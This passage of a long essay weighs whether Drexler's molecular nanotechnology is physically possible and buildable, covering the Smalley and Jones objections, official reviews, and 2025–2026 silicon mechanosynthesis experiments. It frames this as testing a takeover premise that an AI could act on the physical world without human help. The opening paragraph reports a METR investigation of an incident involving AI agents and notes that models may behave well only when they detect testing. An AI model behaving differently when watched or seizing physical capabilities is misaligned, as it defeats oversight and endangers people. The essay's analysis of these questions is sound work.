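Good behaviour in a test proves little if the models can tell that they are being tested. Records of real use would help, as would a search for the cause of the behaviour in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models from an incident in similar situations, and sees value in experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out whether the behaviour goes away. The agreed scope of the July investigation excluded whether there was a wider pattern, whether the agents were willing to do worse, and how their behaviour originated in training. METR also couldn't question the main model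 involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

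## What molecular nanotechnology would be and whether physics allows it

Premise 3 holds that an AI could act on the physical world without human help, and molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is Yudkowsky's main example of how. Arguments about whether MNT is possible often mix three questions: whether physics permits it, whether present tools could lead to it through steps that somebody could build, and whether it would do much better than living cells, which have built things out of molecules for billions of years. A person could consistently believe that physics permits MNT but nobody can build it, or that it would work but do little better than living cells.

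### How it differs from other nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) would build products with nearly every atom in its intended place. Its central step is mechanosynthesis, in which program-controlled machinery positions reactive molecules and holds them while they bond at chosen places. The machinery would also have to work fast enough, and in enough places at once, to make objects of a useful size.

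Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology does none of this. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) notes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US federal research programme, defines the field as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The definition covers carbon nanotubes and other nanomaterials, which manufacturers produce in bulk without positioning individual atoms.

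Ordinary chemistry produces atomically precise molecules, even though the reactants in a flask collide at random. Chemists choose ingredients and conditions so that most reactions happen at the right place on the molecule. In slides for a workshop at the US Department of Energy, Drexler (2015) argued that this approach does not scale, because chemists cannot single out one site on a structure that has thousands of nearly identical ones.

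In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a designed shape by binding to matching stretches of it. The result is precise and programmable. But because the parts self-assemble, each part's structure has to determine where it goes, which makes the parts complex. A machine that placed the parts could use simple, identical ones.

Living cells come closest to molecular nanotechnology. The ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order its instructions specify. The finished chain then folds by itself in water. A cell can make only the materials that its water-based chemistry can handle.

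Some of the confusion about MNT comes from Drexler's popular writing. *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny mobile robots that bond atoms together, and many readers thought they could make anything. Drexler wrote in the same book that they could not build everything that could exist, and he later called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. His more careful proposal is a nanofactory, a box of fixed machinery that makes products from a digital design. GiveWell reports that he is more certain of his analysis of the factory than of the assemblers, so an objection to swarms of free-moving robots may not apply to the factory.

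### Inside Drexler's factory

Drexler first proposed, in *Molecular engineering* (1981), that people could learn to design proteins and use them as parts of machines that position reactive molecules. He worked out a more mechanical version in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which Minsky supervised, and expanded the thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

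The factory in *Nanosystems* starts with a solution of small organic molecules. Each receptor in its walls binds one kind of molecule and carries it inside. A single receptor will sometimes admit the wrong molecule, so Drexler puts several in a row. If each let through one impurity in a thousand, independently of the others, five in a row would let through one in 10¹⁵.

Inside, the machinery works in a vacuum. It converts the molecules into reagents that would bond with almost anything they touched. These would be useless in a flask, but the machinery can use them because it controls what they touch. A tool carrying a few atoms presses them against a chosen spot on the workpiece, a bond forms, and the tool withdraws. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's comparison of such a tool to a stapler that holds a single staple.

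"Mills" do most of this work, using belts and rollers to repeatedly bring together the same two kinds of part. Each mill performs only one operation, but does so quickly. The mills make standard blocks 0.1 to 1 micrometre across, and programmable arms then assemble these into whatever arrangement the design requires. The arms can also make unusual blocks for which no mill exists.

Drexler designed one of these arms in some detail. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and according to Freitas and Merkle it has 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls and power supply. Its bearings use no lubricant because, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains, a molecule of lubricant would be more like a piece of grit at this scale.

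Small blocks then become larger ones over several stages, a process that Drexler calls convergent assembly. If robots built a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, ten levels would separate the car from molecules. Larger machines work more slowly, but they do not slow production, because they process just as much material per unit of floor area. A machine ten times as long that runs at a tenth of the frequency handles blocks with a thousand times the mass, so it processes a hundred times as much material in the same time and takes up a hundred times the floor area.

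The factory has ten stages and would take about an hour to make a product weighing about 1 kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so if it could make all its own parts, it could build another factory in about the same time.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) starts from the point that a factory needs many machines because one would be far too slow. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm that placed a million a second would need about 1.6 trillion years. But an arm with its supports contains only about 10 million atoms, so at that rate it would handle its own mass in ten seconds. If the whole factory took an hour to handle its own mass, there would be plenty of time for slower stages. The arithmetic is therefore sound if the chemistry works almost every time.

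### Performance and errors

Drexler's other estimates are just as far from present engineering. GiveWell lists materials with a tensile strength above 50 billion pascals, roughly 20 times that of strong steel wire, and computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt. A full-sized computer of this kind would perform 10²¹ instructions a second and so draw 100 kilowatts, which is also the rate at which Drexler thinks a cooling system could remove heat from a cubic centimetre.

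Two of the figures look wrong without explanation. His logic gates would give off less than 0.001 attojoules each time they switch. The thermodynamic minimum of about 0.003 attojoules applies only to steps that erase information, which his gates mostly avoid. His estimate that electric motors would convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre describes one tiny motor and should not be scaled up to the size of an engine. A solid cubic centimetre of such motors would convert a gigawatt, and with 100 kilowatts of cooling it would overheat unless it wasted less than one part in 10,000 of that power.

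The error estimates matter most, because a factory that often puts atoms in the wrong place cannot build working machines or copy itself. Drexler's figures vary by design. A popular account from 1991 gives one error in 10¹² operations, and his calculations for the mature arm give one in 10¹⁵. He also described a "minimal" assembler of about 20 million atoms and a hundred moving parts, which Freitas and Merkle say could tolerate one error in 10⁸.

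The table shows what these rates mean if each operation places one carbon atom in a diamond-like material.

| Errors per operation | Errors in a minimal assembler | Errors in a one-micrometre block | Errors in a kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁸ | 0.2 | about 1,800 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.00002 | 0.18 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.00000002 | 0.00018 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

At one error in 10⁸, about four out of five minimal assemblers would come out perfect, so even this crude error rate could be enough for a first machine. Even at the best rate, a one-kilogram product would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms, whereas Drexler's popular account promises large products with "just a few atoms out of place". Only one block in several thousand would contain any, and the factory could discard bad blocks or include spare parts.

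By comparison, chemists are usually pleased with a reaction that works 99 per cent of the time. After a thousand such steps in a row, about one product in 23,000 would be correct.

### Why the machinery has to be stiff

Everything at room temperature vibrates, and a tool that wobbles by the width of an atom will put its load in the wrong place. Stiffness determines how far it wobbles. A tip held in position behaves like a weight on a spring. Pushing it a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Thermal motion gives each such spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Setting the two equal gives

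mean square displacement = kT / kₛ

Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) uses the same formula. Quantum effects add very little for parts as heavy as Drexler's arm.

At 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing this by a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives the arm's mean square displacement, 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres. The typical displacement is the square root of that, 0.02 nanometres. Carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the arm could normally reach the intended site rather than a neighbouring one.

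The rare large wobbles cause the errors, and their frequency falls extremely fast as stiffness rises:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off in one direction or its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 nm | 12% |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 nm | about 4 in a trillion |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 reduces the typical displacement by only 30 per cent but makes large errors more than 200,000 times rarer. Drexler could therefore use ordinary statistics to reach error rates that sound absurdly low to a chemist, provided that the arm is stiff enough and thermal motion is the only source of error.

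It also explains his interest in diamond. A solid diamond rod with the dimensions of his arm would have a bending stiffness of roughly 100 newtons per metre, though a real arm would be much softer because it has joints and a hollow core. Protein is roughly a thousand times softer than diamond, so a protein rod of the same shape would have a stiffness of about 0.1 newtons per metre and a typical displacement of about 0.2 nanometres. It could not be positioned reliably at one atom rather than its neighbour. Drexler accepts that machines made of biological molecules would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately.

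### Diamond as a test case

The concept of MNT covers materials other than diamond, although readers of *Nanosystems* often conclude that it means machines that build diamond. Drexler chose diamond for his most detailed chemistry partly because it would be a superb material for the machines and partly because it is hard to make by mechanosynthesis. Each carbon atom inside a diamond has four strong bonds to its neighbours, so a tool has to add atoms in a crowded space without disturbing the ones already there. Reactions that could do this would probably work for more open structures too. The chapter that describes this chemistry also covers less diamond-like materials and the mechanosynthesis of structures that do not resemble diamond at all.

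The word "diamondoid" can be confusing because chemists use it for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while writers on MNT use it for any very stiff, strongly bonded material. Failing to build diamond would therefore not rule out MNT in silicon carbide, another ceramic or a stiff polymer, although it would be a serious setback for Drexler's designs. Each of these materials would need its own tools and list of reliable reactions.

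### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on MNT came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves all the atoms near the new bond, perhaps 5 to 15 of them. An assembler would need a finger to control each one, and the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom would often cling to the tool instead of coming off in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

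Drexler replied later that year with several co-authors, including Freitas and Merkle. They pointed out that many reactions need only two partners. One can be part of a fixed surface and the other can sit on the end of a single tool, and the surrounding atoms will settle into place without separate fingers to control them. They conceded that stickiness would rule out some reactions but saw no reason to think it ruled out all of them.

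A sticky tool can still release its atoms if they bond more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. If ΔE is the difference in energy, and the atoms have time to settle into equilibrium, the chance that they stay on the tool is about e^(−ΔE/kT). For that chance to be one in 10¹⁵ at room temperature, ΔE has to be about 0.9 electronvolts, a quarter of the energy of an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms. This requirement is demanding but not unreasonable, and a designer can discard every tool that fails to meet it.

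Drexler's group also offered the ribosome as a counterexample. It joins molecules in a programmed order, and neither fat fingers nor sticky fingers prevent it from working, so the two problems cannot be fundamental to all machines that assemble molecules. The group also objected that Smalley had assumed a billion operations a second per assembler. *Nanosystems* proposed a million, and at Smalley's speed the machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds.

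Drexler and Smalley had their last exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water and that water-based chemistry cannot produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry would do the same job without water. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor solvents, and that holding the reactants in position would prevent most side reactions. Smalley replied that most attempts to make two molecules react as intended by pushing them together would give the wrong product.

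Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. His argument that MNT is impossible in principle also fails, because it requires every candidate reaction to go wrong, and he gave reasons only for doubting many of them. His stronger point was that position alone does not determine a reaction. Neighbouring atoms shift, bonds form at unexpected angles, and a tool may damage the surface it works on. Drexler needs a set of reactions that can build every part of the factory, and each reaction must work nearly every time. General principles and the example of the ribosome don't provide that set, so researchers would have to find the reactions one by one, by calculation and experiment.

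### Jones on heat, stickiness and friction

Richard Jones, a physicist formerly at the University of Sheffield, has made a more careful case against the same designs, notably in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He argues that Drexler applied the principles of ordinary mechanical engineering at the nanoscale, where they work badly. His case does not depend on a physical law that forbids MNT.

One reason is Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small things by the molecules around them. Jones thinks it will cause problems for rigid machines with close-fitting parts, whereas cells use it to bring their parts together. Drexler replies with the stiffness calculation and proposes a vacuum to keep stray molecules away. *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that scanning-probe microscopes already position their tips to atomic precision at room temperature.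 This shows that precise positioning is possible despite thermal noise, but the microscopes are large instruments with tiny tips, and an arm 100 nanometres long has much less material to keep it steady.

Another worry is that parts a few nanometres across tend to stick when they touch, because at that size the attraction between nearby surfaces matters far more than weight. In Drexler's bearings, the shaft and the sleeve attract each other strongly. If their atoms are spaced so that the attraction stays almost constant as the shaft turns, it holds the shaft in place without stopping it from turning. This works for smooth surfaces that stay together as they slide. Parts that have to meet and separate, such as a gripper and its block, need a way to overcome the attraction.

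Even a perfectly smooth bearing loses energy to friction, because its moving parts set atoms vibrating and the vibrations spread as heat. In Drexler's models, the main losses grow with the square of the sliding speed, so halving the speed cuts the heat produced per second to a quarter. But these models assume smooth surfaces. A single misplaced atom that catches as it passes would add friction they leave out, so the low error rate matters here too.

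Jones also questioned whether the parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface lack neighbours on one side, so they may rearrange. In a very small sphere of diamond, for instance, the outer layer or two of carbon can spontaneously turn into graphite. A gear whose teeth became graphite would be useless. But this happens to bare surfaces, and the LessWrong discussion gives the counterexample of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice whose outer bonds all end in hydrogen. Chemists can melt it at 270 °C and recrystallise it without turning it into graphite.

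Adamantane shows that a hydrogen coating can protect a finished part, but it is weaker evidence that a half-built part would be stable. To add carbon to a coated surface, a tool first has to pull off some hydrogen, and the exposed atoms could rearrange before the next tool arrives. Drexler's designers would have to check every intermediate shape for this problem, or find an order of steps that avoids unstable shapes.

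The overall point of Jones's objections is that *Nanosystems* treats many problems one at a time, but a factory has to solve all of them at once. For example, the receptors in the wall must bring in molecules from a liquid without letting the liquid through, and the motors must run without spoiling the vacuum. None of the objections proves that the machines cannot work, but an error in the models of friction, adhesion or surface chemistry could make one design fail and not another, and without a working example engineers cannot tell which models are wrong.

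### What living cells prove

Advocates often cite biology as proof that MNT is possible. A bacterium is a programmable molecular system that copies itself, so no law of physics forbids such systems. Bacteria also show that at least some molecular machines can work without heat ruining them.

Living cells don't prove that stiff machines would work in a vacuum, because cells use soft parts in water and depend on the jostling that Drexler wants to suppress. Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, called biological machines a proof of concept for "roughly analogous, although not completely analogous" capabilities in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014). He thought many details of Drexler's vision might turn out to be wrong but that nobody had disproved the basic idea.

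Evolution's failure to produce a diamond factory is weak evidence that one would not work. Sceptics sometimes suggest that evolution would have found rigid machinery if it were a good way to build with molecules. But evolution works by small changes to organisms that have to survive at every step, so it can miss designs that work, such as the jet engine. Its failure is better evidence that no easy path leads from cells to a diamond factory.

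### How outside reviewers judged it

In 2006, at the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Research Council examined the question in its first review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It devoted four pages to the subject and reached no firm conclusion. According to GiveWell, the committee did not identify specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations. But it did not think the calculations could reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and it listed their range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency as unknown. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to laboratory work.

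The committee explained that Drexler's work was hard to judge because it belonged to neither conventional science nor conventional engineering. Scientists mostly test claims about nature, and engineers design things they can build fairly soon. Drexler instead calculated what machines could do if somebody had built them.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more dismissive. Its report found no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. But it covered the subject in only two pages, drawing on the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. GiveWell thought the criticisms seemed to concern the older idea of assemblers and might not apply to the factory.

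The GiveWell review came out of an investigation by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that began as a GiveWell project. Its staff relied on interviews with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and Marblestone, and did not assess the technical arguments. They found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. The interviewees mostly thought it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler might not object, since his proposed factory also uses a limited range.

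These reviews indicate that nobody has found a physical law that MNT would break, and that the arguments for its impossibility are weaker than their fame suggests. The performance figures have much less support, because they depend on reactions and mechanisms working together at error rates no one has demonstrated for a system of this kind.

### Whether there is a path

We may be unable to build a machine that physics permits if only a similar machine can make it. Drexler's stiff arms would be excellent for making more such arms, but the first one has to be made with other tools.

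*Nanosystems* handles this by working backwards from the final factory through earlier generations of machines, each of which only has to be good enough to build the next. Smaller, simpler machines with a sealed workspace could build the factory. Softer machines that work in a liquid could build those, and the softer machines could come from molecules that assemble themselves, such as designed proteins.

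Drexler later sketched one of the early steps as a kind of 3D printer that works in solution. Light signals from outside would control its head, which would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective chemical group from one chosen site on the surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would then bind there. Brownian motion would bring the blocks to the site, so the head would not need to hold them. The design also tolerates floppy parts, because a wobble of 0.2 nanometres matters much less when the blocks are several nanometres wide.

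Jones doubts that soft machines could ever build hard ones. The proposed chain changes material, chemistry and surroundings somewhere between the liquid stage and the vacuum stage, and a machine adapted to one stage is poorly suited to the other. Moriarty preferred starting with scanning-probe microscopes, which avoid the change of chemistry because they can work on hard surfaces in a vacuum. But a microscope places atoms one at a time, so it would have to build something that multiplies its output enormously.

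*Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a paper by advocates of the technology, opens by stating that a great many challenges remain before anyone can demonstrate even feasibility. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought a decade might be enough to develop a form of the technology that could change society, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other people GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. The decade has passed without such a technology, but nobody supplied the investment or the agreement, so this does not refute Drexler and Phoenix's estimate.

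Drexler and Jones also disagree about why the field has moved slowly. Drexler blames the lack of consensus, which keeps money and researchers away. Jones thinks the science is hard, and that nanoscientists have been learning things relevant to *Nanosystems* all along. A determined effort could speed up progress a lot if Drexler is right, but if Jones is right it would run into one experimental problem after another that good designs alone would not solve.

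### Whether it would do better than biology

Even if molecular nanotechnology is possible and someone finds a way to build it, it might not be much better than cells. Drexler's estimates of its performance are, in some respects, far better than typical biological figures.

| | Drexler's estimate | Living cells |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly steps per second for each machine | over 1 million | about 20 for a bacterial ribosome |
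| Errors per step | 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 10,000 for proteins; about 1 in a billion for DNA after repair |
| Strength of materials | over 50 billion pascals | about 1 billion for spider silk |
| Power per cubic metre | over 1 billion watts | roughly 100,000 for muscle |
| Time for the system to copy itself | about an hour | about 20 minutes for a fast-growing bacterium |

As the last row shows, a bacterium copies itself faster than the factory would, although its machines are thousands of times slower, because it is tiny and makes almost everything in parallel. It also needs no operator, lives on sugar and a few salts, repairs itself and tolerates dirt. The factory would need purified molecules, power, cooling and a sealed interior that a single leak could ruin. Marblestone said that using ordinary, impure raw materials would be a major challenge in itself.

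MNT's advantage over cells, if it exists, would be the range of things it could make. Cells cannot produce a fast computer, a jet engine or a sheet of diamond, but a nanofactory could in theory make all three from the same feedstock. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on that range, since an AI that could make only what cells make would have to build its computers some other way. The advantage also depends on the error rate, the least certain of Drexler's figures. If the real rate were one in 10⁸, his minimal assembler would still be possible, but a block one micrometre across would contain about 1,800 errors, and the factory would have to build its larger machines from parts that all had faults.

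## What laboratories have built so far

Drexler's factory needs a set of reactions that a machine can perform at chosen places and that almost always work. Researchers have looked for such reactions since the 1990s. They now have a handful, nearly all on silicon, which they carry out one at a time with a microscope.

### Moving atoms before 2026

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the tip can map single atoms, and it can also push them. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM to arrange xenon atoms on nickel into the company's initials. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so the tip could slide the atoms into place without making or breaking chemical bonds.

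In the 1990s researchers moved on to strong bonds, learning to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. The exposed silicon then reacts with a gas, and physicists have used this to make single-atom transistors. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the operator can choose where a reaction happens but not how the molecule lands. According to Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, the method has placed only a few elements with true atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

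In these experiments an electric current breaks the bond. Mechanosynthesis is supposed to use position and force instead. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues did this in 2003 by pressing a microscope tip against silicon to pull out chosen atoms and put single atoms back. Carbon was harder to work with. In 2019 Katharina Kaiser and colleagues made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using voltage pulses to strip the surplus parts off a larger molecule, but chemists had already joined the carbon atoms in a flask.

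A metal tip makes a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how its last few atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something. The same movement may therefore give different results on different days.

### The nanofactory programme

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build Drexler's factory from diamond. They planned to place carbon on a diamond surface, then build complicated structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

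In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal looked into what had become of the plan. Every publication on the collaboration's list appeared to be theoretical. A typical one simulated a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and presses them onto diamond. The carbon bonded readily to the diamond, but when the tool withdrew, pulling the carbon off again took less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools that met could also fuse. The collaboration later claimed, based on a more advanced simulation, that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Some readers with relevant knowledge thought the claim more plausible than he did, because the first calculation left out vibration.

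Only one experimental group joined the programme. Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who led it, had criticised Drexler's ideas in detail in a 2004 debate but approved of an attempt to test them. The group gave up on diamond after ten months. As far as titotal could find out, only one team had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and without such images an experimenter cannot tell whether the tip has deposited a carbon atom. The group then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that the tip could flip back and forth, but the group never deposited an atom.

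titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", though he thought it had been honest work on a very hard problem. At the current rate of progress he guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

This was a fair reading of the public record, but much of the work had gone private. Damian Allis, who had worked on the diamond programme, wrote that the last diamond papers came out in 2011 and that patent applications then replaced them. He was announcing *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025). One Canadian patent, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, lists Freitas, Merkle and Allis among the inventors and CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, as the owner. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the research.

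### Molecules that stand up

CBN's first experimental paper, from August 2025, dealt with the tools. Huff and colleagues wanted molecules that would attach themselves to silicon with a reactive end pointing upwards. They required each molecule to have a rigid body and legs flexible enough to let it settle into position. The legs also had to match the spacing of the silicon atoms, and the reactive end had to stay stable until use.

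Their example was a very simple molecule, a germanium atom with four short arms. Three arms bond to the silicon and the fourth sticks up, ready to expose a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. The team showed that the molecules stood as intended but didn't yet use them to build anything.

In December 2025 Barrera and colleagues described the microscope that would use such molecules. Its workpiece is the flat top of the moving probe, a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. The tools stand on the surface below, where the sample would normally be. To make the top flat and clean, the team heats the probe to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which leaves a terrace tens of nanometres across. They can repeat this at least a dozen times, so they can clean a spoiled workpiece and use it again.

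When the probe passes over a standing molecule, the current flows through the molecule, which acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. Each molecule is also a tool, and the operator changes tools by moving the probe sideways to another molecule, which can reach the same spot on the workpiece. The molecules are identical apart from how they have landed, so the operator knows what is on the end of the tool, which removes the main weakness of the metal tip.

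Barrera and colleagues first used the microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe, with no voltage applied, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations show how pushing the surfaces together can transfer an atom without heat. When the surfaces are too far apart, a hydrogen atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to reach the tool. At 4 kelvin (−269 °C), the temperature of CBN's later carbon experiments, thermal energy is only about 0.0003 electronvolts, too little to carry the atom across. Pushing the surfaces together shrinks the barrier until it disappears, and the atom moves to the tool, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower. Experimenters can therefore choose the direction of the transfer through their choice of molecule and trigger it by pushing.

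### Placing carbon

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and then added more carbon to them. This is the result closest to what Freitas and Merkle, who are among the co-authors, had originally planned.

The tool is a small adamantane-type cage with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs hold it to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair and keeps it from reacting too soon.

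Hydrogen covers the workpiece, which makes it unreactive. The silicon atoms lie in rows with troughs between them, and the operator first uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough. This leaves two silicon atoms, each ready to form a bond. The operator then moves the tool away from the site, so that the iodine cannot land on the workpiece, and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off.

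Next the operator centres the tool under the two bare atoms, sets the voltage to zero and turns off the automatic height control. The probe moves towards the tool and back. If a new image shows no change, the probe goes 50 picometres further on the next attempt, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The operator repeats these steps until the image changes abruptly, a sign that the end of the tool has changed.

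If everything has gone well, the outer carbon atom has bonded to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the probe retreats, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair, left standing on the silicon, tips over and bonds to the second bare atom, bridging the trough. The operator then moves to an unused molecule to image the result. The next step requires a new tool because the old one no longer carries its carbon.

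With nine of these steps the team drew an X out of 18 carbon atoms. The X is a pattern of nine separate pairs and not one 18-atom molecule. The chemically more interesting step was to bring a second tool up to a pair that was already in place. The new carbon joined the old and formed a chain of four atoms across the trough, a structure that nobody had reported before. The team also built two such chains side by side and counted how often each step worked:

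| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70 per cent chance of building two chains without a mistake, starting from a prepared surface. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

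Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of these, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of leaving its carbon. Another eleven were one-off results whose cause Cowie and colleagues could not identify. The last step in the table also produced the same wrong structure more than once, possibly because the new carbon had bonded to the neighboring finished chain. Such mistakes could become more common as structures get more crowded.

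The carbon comes off the tool surprisingly reliably. The team calculated, using small stand-in molecules, that the bond that has to break takes 5.200 electronvolts to break, while the bond that has to hold would take 5.139. On those numbers alone, the carbon should come away with the tool at least as often as it stays on the silicon. The team's fuller simulation does predict the transfer, but such small differences are hard to calculate, so the success rate had to be measured in the experiment.

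### One atom in the tool

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much the result depends on the surface. The team used the same carbon tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating or the prepared pairs of sites. The tool left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. At this rate, five successes in a row happen about one time in 20, and the team could not aim for structures needing more than about five steps.

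The team then made a tool to carry out the side reaction deliberately. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and it never left its carbon behind. Blue and colleagues call this perfect selectivity, but a tool that failed 3 per cent of the time would complete 100 attempts without a failure about one time in 20.

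The operators used the new tool to carve an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms. One step left a stray silicon atom on the surface. They saw it in the next image and removed it with another tool, which is the first example of error correction in this work.

### How far to trust the results

All four papers are preprints, which go online before other scientists have reviewed them. The listing for *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), a talk at a Canadian physics congress in June 2026, describes the December paper as "submitted for peer review". CBN staff also presented the microscope to German physicists in *Towards Atomically Precise Fabrication through STM with Flat, Crystalline Probes*. Conference talks let specialists ask questions, but they don't replace having another laboratory repeat the work.

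Every experiment in the series comes from this one company, which has filed patents on the technique and hopes to sell products based on it. Blue and colleagues state that the underlying data are the company's intellectual property, though academics may ask for them. Without these data, outsiders can study the published images but cannot check the count of successes and failures.

The identification of the carbon structures is also indirect. An STM records how easily electrons flow, but does not identify the element of each atom. Cowie and colleagues infer the carbon pair from how well the image matches a simulation, the repeatable changes in the tool and the failure of other structures to fit. They also report that a different chemical method has produced the same feature on bare silicon. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker because the simulated image contains a dark line that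 the real one lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution. Their interpretation is probably right, but confirmation by an independent group with its own instrument could make it much more secure.

The most detailed outside comment is *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics newsletter, whose readers hope that such technology will one day repair frozen patients. Despite that interest, the essay is fairly careful. It describes the work as early experimental science, not manufacturing, and lists independent replication among the open questions. It also reports, from conference abstracts, that CBN is moving on to carbon groups that carry hydrogen. These groups have a front and a back, so the tool would have to control their orientation when placing them.

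### What is still missing

If the results hold up, they refute Smalley's claim that "fat" and "sticky" fingers make controlled bonding of this kind impossible. A tool in a vacuum carries two carbon atoms to a chosen place and releases them there more than nine times out of ten. The *Mechanosynthesis* essay rightly concludes that the fingers are a design problem in these limited systems. But the bare-silicon experiment suggests that Smalley was also right to expect unwanted reactions. Exact positioning alone was not enough, and the team raised the success rate from 54 to 93 per cent by preparing the site.

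The experiments provide much less evidence about Jones's objections, which concern machines with moving parts. Nobody at CBN has made a bearing, a gear or an arm. The work also avoids most of the problem of heat. By Drexler's stiffness formula, thermal wobble is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so a tool at 4 kelvin wobbles about a ninth as far as it would at room temperature. An arm at room temperature would have to be about 75 times as stiff to be equally steady. The silicon removal at 77 kelvin is a harder test, because the wobble there is about half its room-temperature value.

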